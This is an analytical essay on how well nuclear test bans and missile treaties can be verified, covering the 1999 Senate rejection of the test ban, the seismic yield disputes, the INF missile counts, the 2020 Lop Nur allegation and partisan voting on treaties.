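The evidence for the factor of 70 is thin. It comes from Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton American explosion in 1966, set off in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion. Lott was applying the result to an explosion about 180 times as large. Sykes found only two other nuclear explosions that tested decoupling. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity left by a 64-kiloton explosion. The cavity was too small to decouple the new explosion fully, and many seismic stations recorded it. In 1985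 the United States set off 0.02 kilotons in soft rock. As far as is known, nobody has decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock or in a mined salt cavity.

Supporters can argue from the lack of tests that no government could count on decoupling to work, while opponents can argue that nobody knows its limits. In the Sterling test, decoupling reduced low-frequency seismic waves by a factor of about 70 but high-frequency waves by a factor of less than 20. High-frequency waves fade faster with distance, so they are most useful to stations near the test. Data from stations in Russia, Central Asia, China and Mongolia became available during the 1990s, so Sykes thought 20 was the more realistic figure for Russian salt.

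The table shows the approximate explosion size, in kilotons, needed to reach each of three detection levels. Novaya Zemlya is Russia's Arctic test site.

| Detection level | Undisguised | Factor of 20 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 4: worldwide design level, where waves travel well | 0.2–0.5 | 4–10 | 14–35 |
| About magnitude 3: Russia's thick salt deposits | 0.02–0.04 | 0.4–0.7 | 2–3 |
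| Magnitude 1.84: Novaya Zemlya on 23 September 1999 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Sykes gives the decoupled figures for Russian salt and the undisguised figures in the other two rows. The rest are simple multiplication or division. A senator who used the worldwide design level and a factor of 70 could say that a test of 14 kilotons or more might go unnoticed, while one who used the level for Russian salt and a factor of 20 could say that the detection limit was below one kiloton. These figures don't show that anybody could dig the cavity needed. Hiding 14 to 35 kilotons at a depth of 820 metres would take a cavity between 120 and 165 metres across.

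The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America published a joint statement on 6 October, after a year of preparation. They said that only countries with long testing experience could credibly use decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and only for tests of up to a few kilotons. They also said that no country could count on hiding a programme of tests, even small ones, and that the world's combined monitoring resources would meet the treaty's verification goals.

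This statement was the most authoritative technical judgement available to senators, but it used the same phrase, "a few kilotons", for the largest test that could credibly be hidden and for the American goal for identifying a hidden test. The goal left little room for useful cheating if both phrases meant 2 kilotons, but more room if the goal meant 5 and Russia could hide 4. The statement was only two days old when Lott spoke, and Sykes says that nobody challenged the claims about decoupling during the debate.

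### Would a test too small to detect be worth conducting?

Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, told the Senate that the treaty could be "effectively verified", which he defined much as Nitze had in the INF debate. William Cohen, the defense secretary, was confident that the United States would detect tests large and numerous enough to undermine its deterrent. Both men assumed, as Harold Brown had in 1979, that cheating too small to detect would not matter much.

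Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the weapons laboratories, gave the main evidence for that assumption. He said that without tests of substantial yield, a country would struggle to build compact fission weapons and could have essentially no confidence in a large hydrogen bomb. He cited a 1995 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that useful tests of a hydrogen bomb would need to exceed about 10 kilotons. He granted that nobody could be certain a country had not tested below 10 kilotons, but said studies had found such tests minimally useful for developing a hydrogen bomb.

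Sykes also cited the American test record. Between 1980 and 1984, the most common yields were between 7 and 20 kilotons, and only about 5 percent of tests were below one kiloton. He took this to mean that small tests had a low priority. But the United States could test openly in those years, so the record shows what weapon designers preferred when they could choose larger tests. A country that could test only in secret might still find small tests better than none.

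Garwin's figure of 10 kilotons also applies only to hydrogen bombs. He said that a country new to nuclear weapons might want a fission bomb of 5 kilotons. A designer who wanted an even smaller bomb could test it at full power with a smaller explosion. In 1999, a military intelligence assessment circulating at the Pentagon claimed that Russia was developing a low-yield battlefield weapon through tests in granite caverns on Novaya Zemlya.

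Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, made the opponents' most serious argument about small tests. He told the Senate that if the United States kept to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection, "we will be at an intolerable disadvantage". The argument holds even if a small test could not produce a new hydrogen bomb, as long as rivals learned something useful from tests that American scientists were not allowed to do. As head of a weapons laboratory, Robinson had both expertise and an institutional interest in the question.

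Both supporters and opponents of the treaty cited Robinson. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000) shows that Joseph Biden submitted a list of prominent supporters at the committee's hearing on 7 October. The list included Robinson and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore. Six days later Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma read out Robinson's warning to argue that the directors did not support the treaty. Meier thought the directors had changed their testimony somewhat, perhaps because they hoped for more money or a return to testing, but he offered no direct evidence for either motive.

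### False alarm at Novaya Zemlya

Two years before the debate, the United States had wrongly suspected Russia of a nuclear test. On 14 August 1997, American intelligence observed Russia carrying out a subcritical experiment at Novaya Zemlya. Two days later, a small seismic event occurred in the region. On 18 August, the CIA sent a high-priority alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (R. Jeffrey Smith, 1997). American diplomats complained to the Russian ambassador in Washington and to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow.

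The event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea. American analysts first located it using only two seismic stations, both in southern Scandinavia. Sykes says that someone then entered the position of an old nuclear test as its location. Within hours the monitoring system's data centre had placed it well offshore, and over the next few weeks seismologists in four countries identified it as an earthquake.

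In November the CIA said that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site, but the agency still would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. A packed nuclear explosion of the same magnitude would have had a yield of about 50 tons. With a decoupling factor of 70, the yield would have been 3.5 kilotons, roughly the size the United States wanted to be able to identify. Analysts therefore could not dismiss such an event because it was small, and they had to know where it had happened.

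Supporters thought the episode showed that seismologists could settle such a case even when the CIA got it wrong. But it also raises doubts about how a government would use the evidence, because officials still accused Russia even though the better data existed within hours.

### The CIA's assessment of October 1999

On 3 October 1999, three days after Lott first asked for a vote, The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded in a new assessment that it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance with the treaty (Roberto Suro, reprinted as *CIA unable to precisely track Russian nuclear testing*, 1999). Activity at Novaya Zemlya, including two events in September, had prompted the assessment. Satellites had repeatedly observed the kind of activity that comes before and after a small nuclear test, but the seismic data in between were not good enough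 to show what had happened.

Some intelligence officials believed that Russia had repeatedly tested, but the CIA did not say that Russia had cheated. Officials told Suro that the main point was uncertainty, and that the assessment refined the agency's earlier views without changing them dramatically. The Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA* also reported Moscow's statement that the September events involved only conventional explosives. An American official suggested that one of them might have been a subcritical experiment, but Russia denied having conducted any that year.

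According to Suro, the CIA had said that it could not tell a very small nuclear test from a conventional explosion. In the Senate debate, two senators turned this limited finding into a much broader one. Helms said the agency had repeatedly made clear that the treaty "cannot be verified". Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire cited the press reports in the Congressional Record and also concluded that the treaty was not verifiable. The CIA's finding does make the treaty unverifiable for a senator who insists that even the smallest test be detectable, but it does not show that the United States would miss a test of several kilotons.

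Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, replied that the United States would have the same trouble detecting small tests if it rejected the treaty, and would have fewer sensors and no right to request inspections. Republican leaders answered that Russia and China had a history of deception, so the treaty was worthless unless the United States could check compliance on its own. Their concern was reasonable, but it did not make the treaty worthless, because more stations near Russian territory would make deception harder even if they could not rule it out.

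Sykes later tried to estimate how large the suspected events of 8 and 23 September could have been. No station recorded anything from the site on 23 September, although Norwegian seismologists calculated that they would probably have detected an event as small as magnitude 1.84. Sykes concluded that an undisguised explosion that day must have been smaller than about one ton, and that one Russia had fully decoupled in hard rock was unlikely to have exceeded about 15 tons.

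These limits are consistent with the other data. Extending the line from the two Kazakh explosions down to magnitude 1.84 gives a yield of about three quarters of a ton. Sykes's figure of 15 tons implies a decoupling factor of about 15. An opponent might call that factor too low, but even a factor of 70 would allow only about 70 tons, a thousandth of what Lott said Russia could hide. Sykes also doubted the story about granite caverns, because the test site has no granite. Large, deep caves there usually contain water, which would carry the shock into the rock.

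But Sykes gave precise limits for only one of the two dates. For other times he said only that the possible yields were "somewhat larger". He also argued that Russia could learn nothing from an explosion of 1 to 15 tons that it could not learn from a legal subcritical experiment. That claim is about weapon design rather than seismology, and Robinson, who knew more about weapon design, was worried about tests below the limit of detection. Sykes's claim that the team behind the 1997 mistake had "undoubtedly" misinformed senators in 1999 is weaker still, because he gave no evidence for it.

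He published his calculation the following spring, so the treaty's opponents did not have to answer it before the vote. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, came closest to an answer in a letter that Helms put in the Congressional Record on the last day of debate. Kissinger wrote that almost all experts agreed tests below some yield could not be verified, and that a cheat could raise that threshold by technical means. He did not know how supporters could be sure that small tests would stay unimportant "in an age of rapidly exploding technology". He thought the treaty's indefinite duration made the problem worse.

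Kissinger was worried about what small tests might teach in 20 or 30 years, so no measurement from 1999 could refute him. That is a real drawback of a permanent treaty, but his argument would count against any permanent ban with a detection threshold, however low. He also ignored that seismic monitoring, which had improved a great deal since 1960, could be expected to keep improving along with weapons technology.

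### Thirteen days

Democrats had wanted Senate action on the treaty for two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking Helms for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota promised to obstruct the Senate's business until it took up the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). On 22 September Berger and the Democratic leaders agreed to press for a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March. They thought there was little risk that Lott would call a quick vote instead, the Acronym Institute reports.

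A week later Lott and Helms proposed a vote on 7 October. Democrats negotiated for more time and on 1 October accepted 14 hours of debate, with a vote as early as 12 October. No senator blocked this agreement, though any one of them could have.

The treaty's opponents were much better prepared than its supporters. Sykes wrote that the staffs of Senators Paul Coverdell and Jon Kyl had secretly spent months compiling briefing books against the treaty, and that one of Helms's aides had worked on the arguments for two years. The staffs gave the books to senators likely to vote no, so nobody on the other side could check the technical claims beforehand. The Clinton administration had put no senior official in charge of winning the vote. A group of Princeton physicists came to Washington in early October to persuade undecided senators but could not find any.

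The two parties disagreed about how much scrutiny the treaty had received. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, counted one day of hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee, compared with 19 for START and 14 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Helms counted seven hearings in three committees. When he called the 7 October session the Foreign Relations Committee's final hearing, Biden remarked that it was also the first. According to Sykes, the only witness in the hearings who dealt specifically with verification was John Gordon, the CIA's deputy director, who testified in secret.

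Senators also had a five-hour closed briefing. Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, described its effect in the Congressional Record. John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had told Republicans that the evidence was good enough to justify voting no. When Specter asked, Warner agreed that it could also justify voting yes, depending on how one looked at it.

By then supporters knew they would lose, and Clinton asked in writing for a delay. Daschle said nearly 60 senators favoured one. But Lott wanted a promise that the treaty would not come back in 2000, an election year, and Clinton would not give it. On 13 October the Senate voted 55 to 45 to return to the treaty, with every Democrat opposed. Later that day it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". The treaty was 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, and only four Republicans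 supported it.

Doubts about detection were only one reason the Senate rejected the treaty. Other objections would have remained even with a perfect seismic network. Six former defense secretaries had written to Lott that confidence in American warheads would decline without tests, and Kyl spent much of his opening speech in the Congressional Record on that problem. Richard Lugar, a Republican whom both parties respected on arms control, doubted that the treaty could be verified, but he also complained that it had no effective penalty for a country caught testing.

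After the vote, most Senate Republicans still wanted the United States to continue the testing moratorium it had observed since 1992, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). The country would therefore still face the disadvantage Robinson had described, since it would not test while others might do so below the limit of detection. A president could end a moratorium more easily than a treaty, but by rejecting the treaty the United States gave up, for the time being, the right to ask for inspections at Novaya Zemlya.

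## What happened when disputed estimates could be checked?

Checking a detection estimate requires knowing what the other government did, and usually only that government knows. The clearest exception involves an older agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974 and which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For much of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. American scientists were then allowed to measure a Soviet explosion with a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb.

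### Why Soviet tests looked too large

Seismic stations all over the world easily record a 150-kiloton explosion, so nobody doubted that the United States would notice one. The dispute was about size. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the formula that linked an explosion's yield to the magnitude of its P waves, the fast seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior:

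magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield, which were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, which weakens seismic waves passing through it. An explosion there therefore produces a smaller signal at distant stations than an equal explosion at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which lay over cooler rock. The bias correction is meant to account for this difference. An analyst who leaves it out will overestimate the size of the Soviet explosion.

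American scientists had already seen this happen with one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true figure.

To remedy this, the treaty required each country to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area, so that analysts could fit a separate formula to each area. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete test ban instead. Later, some senators held back because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, which delayed the data exchange that would have helped improve those measurements.

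### Half a correction

Soon after the two countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the Air Force office that runs the American seismic network reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests.

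Magnitude is logarithmic, so with half the correction, yield is still overestimated by the square root of the original factor. If LONGSHOT's factor of 3.75 had also applied in Kazakhstan, which may not be exactly true, a legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like 560 kilotons with no correction. With half the correction, it would have looked like 290 kilotons, nearly twice the limit.

The panel's choice was defensible for an office whose main job was to avoid missing a large Soviet test, even if that meant more false alarms. The choice became a problem when officials reported the resulting alarms to Congress as "likely" violations.

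Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that by 1987 an interagency committee was split three to three. The State Department, the CIA and the Energy Department, which owned the weapons laboratories, did not think it likely that the Soviet Union had broken the limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office did. According to Hafemeister, the disagreement was over the size of the bias correction. Reagan broke the tie in favour of "likely".

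Officials also gave Congress a misleading account of random error. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, testified in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The method had a factor-of-2 uncertainty, which means that if the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300. A yield of 300 is therefore at the edge of the range and unlikely. A 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance of being estimated at 600 or more, so Soviet planners could not have relied on getting a low estimate.

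Analysts could also have reduced the random error by combining measurements from different kinds of seismic wave. If each kind has a factor-of-2 uncertainty and the errors are independent, combining *n* kinds reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^(1/√*n*), or about 1.6 for two kinds and 1.5 for three. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the measurements share, and the American charge depended on such a bias.

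### The Reagan administration's case

Barker's better argument was that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields and were extrapolating from tests in distant places with different rock. That was largely true in 1987, because no American had measured a Soviet explosion at the site. He also argued that large violations would matter, because most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, and a test of 300 to 450 kilotons could help develop them.

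The administration wanted to measure yields on site with CORRTEX, a system in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. However, a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also could not measure secret tests, because someone has to install the cable beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations would measure yields about as well.

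William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, defended the charge in June 1988. He told a House committee that the United States wanted to confirm "beyond reasonable doubt" that the Soviet Union was complying and could not yet do so, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that it was violating the treaty. That conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to confirm compliance is not evidence of a violation.

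The administration also undermined its complaint about missing data by rejecting a 1987 proposal from members of Congress to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had seemed willing to allow them.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in order to delay one. Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had just left the administration and himself opposed a ban. He wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on it would help them resist demands for a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine had interests too. One worked for a consortium of university seismologists that was installing stations in the Soviet Union, and the other for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had already installed stations there. But the case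 for a larger bias correction rested on seismology and did not depend on whether administration officials were sincere.

### What the joint experiment showed

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX measurements in Nevada put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to a *Washington Post* report. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind American officials had called unreliable, had put it at 140. Paul Robinson, then an American negotiator and later the director of Sandia, said the yield was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, because a legal test could produce a reading of 163 kilotons within the method's stated error. The same allowance for error should have been made for Soviet tests that measured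 slightly above the limit.

Hafemeister writes that the measurement in Kazakhstan vindicated the higher bias correction that the geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden had argued for. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but all of them fell within the scatter seismologists would expect if every test had been legal. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. That September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, with new verification rules.

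Outsiders could check only part of this. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, four of which had suitable recordings from a station in Norway. For all four, the yields estimated from the recordings were within 30 percent of the published figures. The United States refused to release six more yields that the Soviet Union had given it, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to their publication. The four published yields were also the Soviet Union's own figures, so the American cable measurement in Kazakhstan is stronger evidence.

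The experiment discredited the American finding of "likely" violations by showing that the correction used to reach it was too small. It did not test whether the United States would have detected an occasional deliberate explosion of 200 kilotons, which random error could easily have hidden.

### Missiles under SALT II and the INF Treaty

SALT II never entered into force, so there is less to check. The best example is the SS-25, which an official report of March 1993 listed as a second new type of missile, when SALT II allowed only one. The United States noticed it, as Harold Brown had said it would notice a new missile. But the Soviet Union maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an old missile, the SS-13, and the two governments never agreed on how the missiles compared. It was a dispute over measuring small changes from an uncertain baseline, which Senator Humphrey had worried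 about in 1980.

Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, reports that the Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s under the treaty, the last of them in May 1991. This figure matches the Soviet declaration and confirms that the CIA's original estimate was too low. Hafemeister counts 1,846 Soviet missiles of all types destroyed, as well as 825 launchers, including 509 for the SS-20.

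None of this disproves the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of 1,000 to 1,200 SS-20s, because the dispute was about undeclared missiles. If the agency was right, about 350 to 550 SS-20s were undeclared. No such stock is publicly known to have been found. The March 1993 report contains many complaints, including that SS-20s were briefly parked outside the boundaries of two destruction sites, but Hafemeister's excerpts from it mention no hidden force.

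The Soviet collapse makes this silence more informative. Hiding hundreds of missiles would have involved guards, crews and factory workers, and after 1991 some of them would have been citizens of new countries with little reason to protect Moscow's secrets. A hidden force of several hundred missiles therefore looks improbable. The silence is weaker evidence against a few dozen hidden missiles, or against a larger stock that the Soviet army scrapped quietly before anyone talked. No one has tested the administration's fallback argument that hidden missiles would soon become unreliable without flight tests.

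### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

American intelligence did miss some banned missiles, though of another type. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile covered by the treaty. Until then the United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any, and together they held 72. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, so the United States had been unaware of nearly a quarter of the combined total.

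American inspectors had been visiting Soviet missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since 1988, but they did not find these missiles because they could enter only the sites on the treaty's list. The missiles' owner revealed them a few months after the Berlin Wall fell.

Whether the SS-23s broke the treaty is less clear. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty entered into force, and the three countries were not parties to it. In 1991 the American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably" violated the rules on destroying the missiles' re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads. But American negotiators had never asked about missiles held by allies, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing I missiles.

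The SS-23s are the best evidence that critics in the 1988 debate were right to worry about undeclared missiles. They also show that a count can be badly wrong with little military effect, since 72 shorter-range missiles added little to what the Soviet Union could already fire at Western Europe.

### Five or six years to an accusation

A later violation tested Nitze's separate claim to senators that the United States would detect the flight tests a banned missile needs. Most accounts date Russia's first tests of the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, to 2008. The United States raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in July 2014, five and six years after those tests. Russia denies the accusation.

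Some of that delay may have had little to do with sensors. At a 2019 House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019), Paula DeSutter, a former verification official who had opposed New START, criticised the Obama administration for failing to raise the violation between 2010 and 2013. If she was right that there was already a violation to raise in 2010, the administration took at least three years to complain about it. But she had left office before 2010. Analysts may also have needed that time, because a cruise missile's range is hard to judge from outside and Russia could legally test similar missiles from ships and aircraft.

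The case doesn't show how well inspections work, because the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, and the United States then had only its own intelligence to rely on.

It is also unclear whether detection came "in time to respond". Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, told the same hearing that the allies had seen the evidence and accepted that Russia was in breach. He thought that Russia had so far deployed the missile only with conventional warheads, and that existing American programmes could offset the military advantage it gave Russia. If so, the warning came early enough. But diplomacy did not remove the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

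### Small nuclear tests since 1999

In 2002 a National Academies committee reviewed the technical objections from the previous debate on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute lists a former director of Sandia, a former Livermore bomb designer and a university seismologist among its members. The committee estimated that an undisguised explosion in hard rock could be detected down to about 0.1 kilotons across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It thought nobody could confidently hide an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons in a cavity.

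A second Academies study, in 2012, gave a similar figure. It put the monitoring system's threshold at 90 tons with 90 percent confidence in parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa where seismic waves travel well. *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020), a review from the Livermore laboratory, reports the figure. Goodwin had designed nuclear weapons at the laboratory and later run its weapons programme.

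These studies were still estimates, though better documented than those senators had in 1999. In October 2006, North Korea put the monitoring system to a real test by exploding a device of about 0.6 kilotons. The system detected the explosion even though its network was unfinished, and it has detected all five of North Korea's declared nuclear tests since.

Trent Lott told the Senate in 1999 that the system could not detect a test that looked like 1 kiloton. In 2006, stations detected a North Korean explosion smaller than that, so he was wrong, at least for that part of the world. His own example of a decoupled 70-kiloton test now counts against him, because by his arithmetic it would produce a larger signal than the North Korean explosion did.

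But North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and is not known to have tried to muffle them. The 2006 test therefore supports only the claim about undisguised explosions. Senator Jon Kyl suggested in 1999 that Russia and China might have been testing secretly in cavities for years, and that has still not been checked.

Another prediction from 1999 was half right. Sandy Berger had said that rejecting the treaty would leave the United States with fewer sensors and no right to request inspections. Most of the planned sensor network was built anyway, with 307 of 337 facilities operating by early 2026. But the United States still has no right to request inspections, because the treaty has never entered into force.

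### The accusations against Russia and China

Most of the accusations since then concern explosions too small for the monitoring system to identify. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of low-yield testing, which Moscow denied. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* reports that the test ban organisation confirmed Russia's compliance at the time. The organisation's monitoring system could not have confirmed this for very small explosions. In late 2025 the White House ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing, saying that other countries were already testing.

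In February 2026 American officials made the much more specific claim that China had conducted a nuclear test at its Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume testing.

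The test ban organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), first said that its system had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Eleven days later, after more questions, it said the system had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the system can detect an event without identifying it. The CTBTO said that it can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more, that these events were far smaller, and that it could not determine their cause from this data alone.

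Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian group that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from only one station, and he thought the event could still be natural. Yeaw described one explosion, but the organisation described two events. The coordinates it published for them are roughly 60 kilometres apart, although locations based on so little data could be far off.

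If it was an explosion, its estimated yield depends almost entirely on how China set it off. Extrapolating from the chemical explosions in Kazakhstan that Sykes cited gives about 10 tons for an undisguised explosion of magnitude 2.75. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that experiments with chemical explosives in tunnel-like cavities have produced decoupling factors of about 5 to 10, which would raise the yield to between 50 and 100 tons. A large spherical cavity with a decoupling factor of 70 would raise it to about 700 tons. Press reports had mentioned yields in the hundreds of tonnes, which would require better decoupling than those experiments achieved.

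Kitov reprocessed the monitoring system's data for three days around the date, using a method that compares faint signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. It found 30 possible events in a region that includes Lop Nur. Twenty fell in a nine-hour stretch of the day, which suggested mining and other industry, and he attributed none to a nuclear test. No analyst had reviewed these automatic results. The method also works best where it has recordings of earlier events close by, so it could miss an explosion at a new spot.

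He adds that a country might hide about 1 kiloton in a cavity 20 metres in radius, although leaking gas could give it away. As a precedent, he cites a Soviet explosion in a salt cavity that he says seismic stations outside the country did not detect. He appears to mean the 1976 explosion, one of the few nuclear explosions that have tested decoupling. Seismologists still disagree about it, and Sykes says that many stations recorded it.

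The Lop Nur dispute supports the 1999 opponents' claim that nobody could verify a ban on the smallest tests, since nobody outside China has been able to settle the case. It doesn't support their claims about tests of tens of kilotons. Péczeli and Goodwin report that in April 1993 the American agencies involved had unanimously recommended a limit of 1 kiloton, which they were confident they could verify. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then pressed for a ban on all tests, which Clinton adopted in 1995. The test that China allegedly conducted would probably have been legal under the 1-kiloton limit.

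### What a clean record is worth

Poor monitoring can produce a clean record, because undetected violations never enter it. Yet when a treaty runs for 20 years and nobody finds a violation, supporters tend to credit the monitoring. The table uses invented numbers to compare three monitoring systems, assuming a 20 percent chance that a government cheats.

| Chance of detecting cheating, if it happens | Chance of a clean record | Chance that the government cheated, given a clean record |
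|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 2% |
| 50% | 90% | 11% |
| 10% | 98% | 18% |

The worst monitoring system is the most likely to produce a clean record, because it misses nearly all cheating. Good monitoring may also deter cheating, but even if the best system cut the chance of cheating from 20 to 5 percent, its chance of a clean record would rise to about 96 percent, still slightly below the worst system's.

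The last column helps explain why a decade without detected cheating rarely changes anybody's mind. A senator who trusts the monitoring will see a 2 percent chance of hidden cheating, and one who distrusts it will see an 18 percent chance. They would need to agree on how reliable the monitoring is before they could agree on what the clean record means.

Discovered violations are also a poor guide to the rate of detection. American intelligence missed the 72 SS-23 missiles, but nobody can say what share of all hidden missiles that was without knowing how many others there were.

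Experiments with known answers, such as LONGSHOT and the joint experiment, avoid this problem. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a recent addition, in which the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. The aim is to better detect the kind of test that China allegedly carried out. The results should show how strong a signal escapes from an American-built tunnel in familiar rock, but analysts will still have to guess how closely a Chinese tunnel resembles it.

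## Do detection estimates shape positions on a treaty, or do positions shape the estimates?

Senators may study the detection estimates and then decide how to vote. Or they may decide first, because of their party or their view of the other country, and then cite whichever estimates suit them. The two cases look alike from the outside, because either way the senator gives a speech citing estimates that support the vote.

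The two accounts lead to different predictions, though. If estimates decide votes, new information about monitoring should change some votes, treaties with more inspection should win more support, and which president signed them should matter little. If arguments about verification mostly express opinions senators already held, votes should follow party and ideology, senators should commit to a position before the hearings, and a senator who loses the argument about detection should still vote the same way. Goldwater did roughly this in 1979, when he came to think SALT II was verifiable but still planned to vote against it.

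*The Politics of Verification* (1999), by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, treats verification as a political problem in itself rather than a technical one that politicians distort. On that view, it could both be true that estimates shape positions and that positions shape estimates, since a senator can care about detection and also have a view of the treaty before hearing any estimates.

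### What the votes show

C. James DeLaet and James Scott studied Senate arms control votes from 1960 to 2001 and found that partisanship had become increasingly important, according to Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*. An essay from the Social Science Research Council lists their paper among those that found the parties moving apart on foreign policy.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) gives the party breakdown for each major treaty. The table uses its figures for Republican senators who voted.

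| Treaty | Signed | President who signed it | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Johnson (Democrat) | 80% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 100% |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 91% |
| START II | 1993 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 7% |
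| SORT | 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 100% |
| New START | 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 32% |

Democratic support never fell below 83 percent, whoever was president. Republicans supported every treaty that a Republican president signed, but since the 1990s most Republicans have opposed those that a Democrat signed.

The vote on SORT, the 2002 treaty with Russia, is hard to explain if senators decide based on whether cheating can be detected. SORT had no verification provisions, yet no senator voted against it. New START included inspections but lost the votes of two thirds of the Republicans. A 2010 opinion piece in HuffPost complained that critics had called verification unnecessary for SORT and then said it could not catch Russian cheating under New START. It called these arguments "mutually exclusive", but they aren't quite, because someone could have trusted Russia in 2002 and stopped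 trusting it by 2010. Democrats had also voted for SORT, so they too were willing to accept a treaty without verification when they saw little reason to worry.

The list has only eight treaties, and they differ in much more than the president's party. Jeong also points out that presidents rarely submit a treaty unless they expect overwhelming support, so the list leaves out treaties that senators would have rejected.

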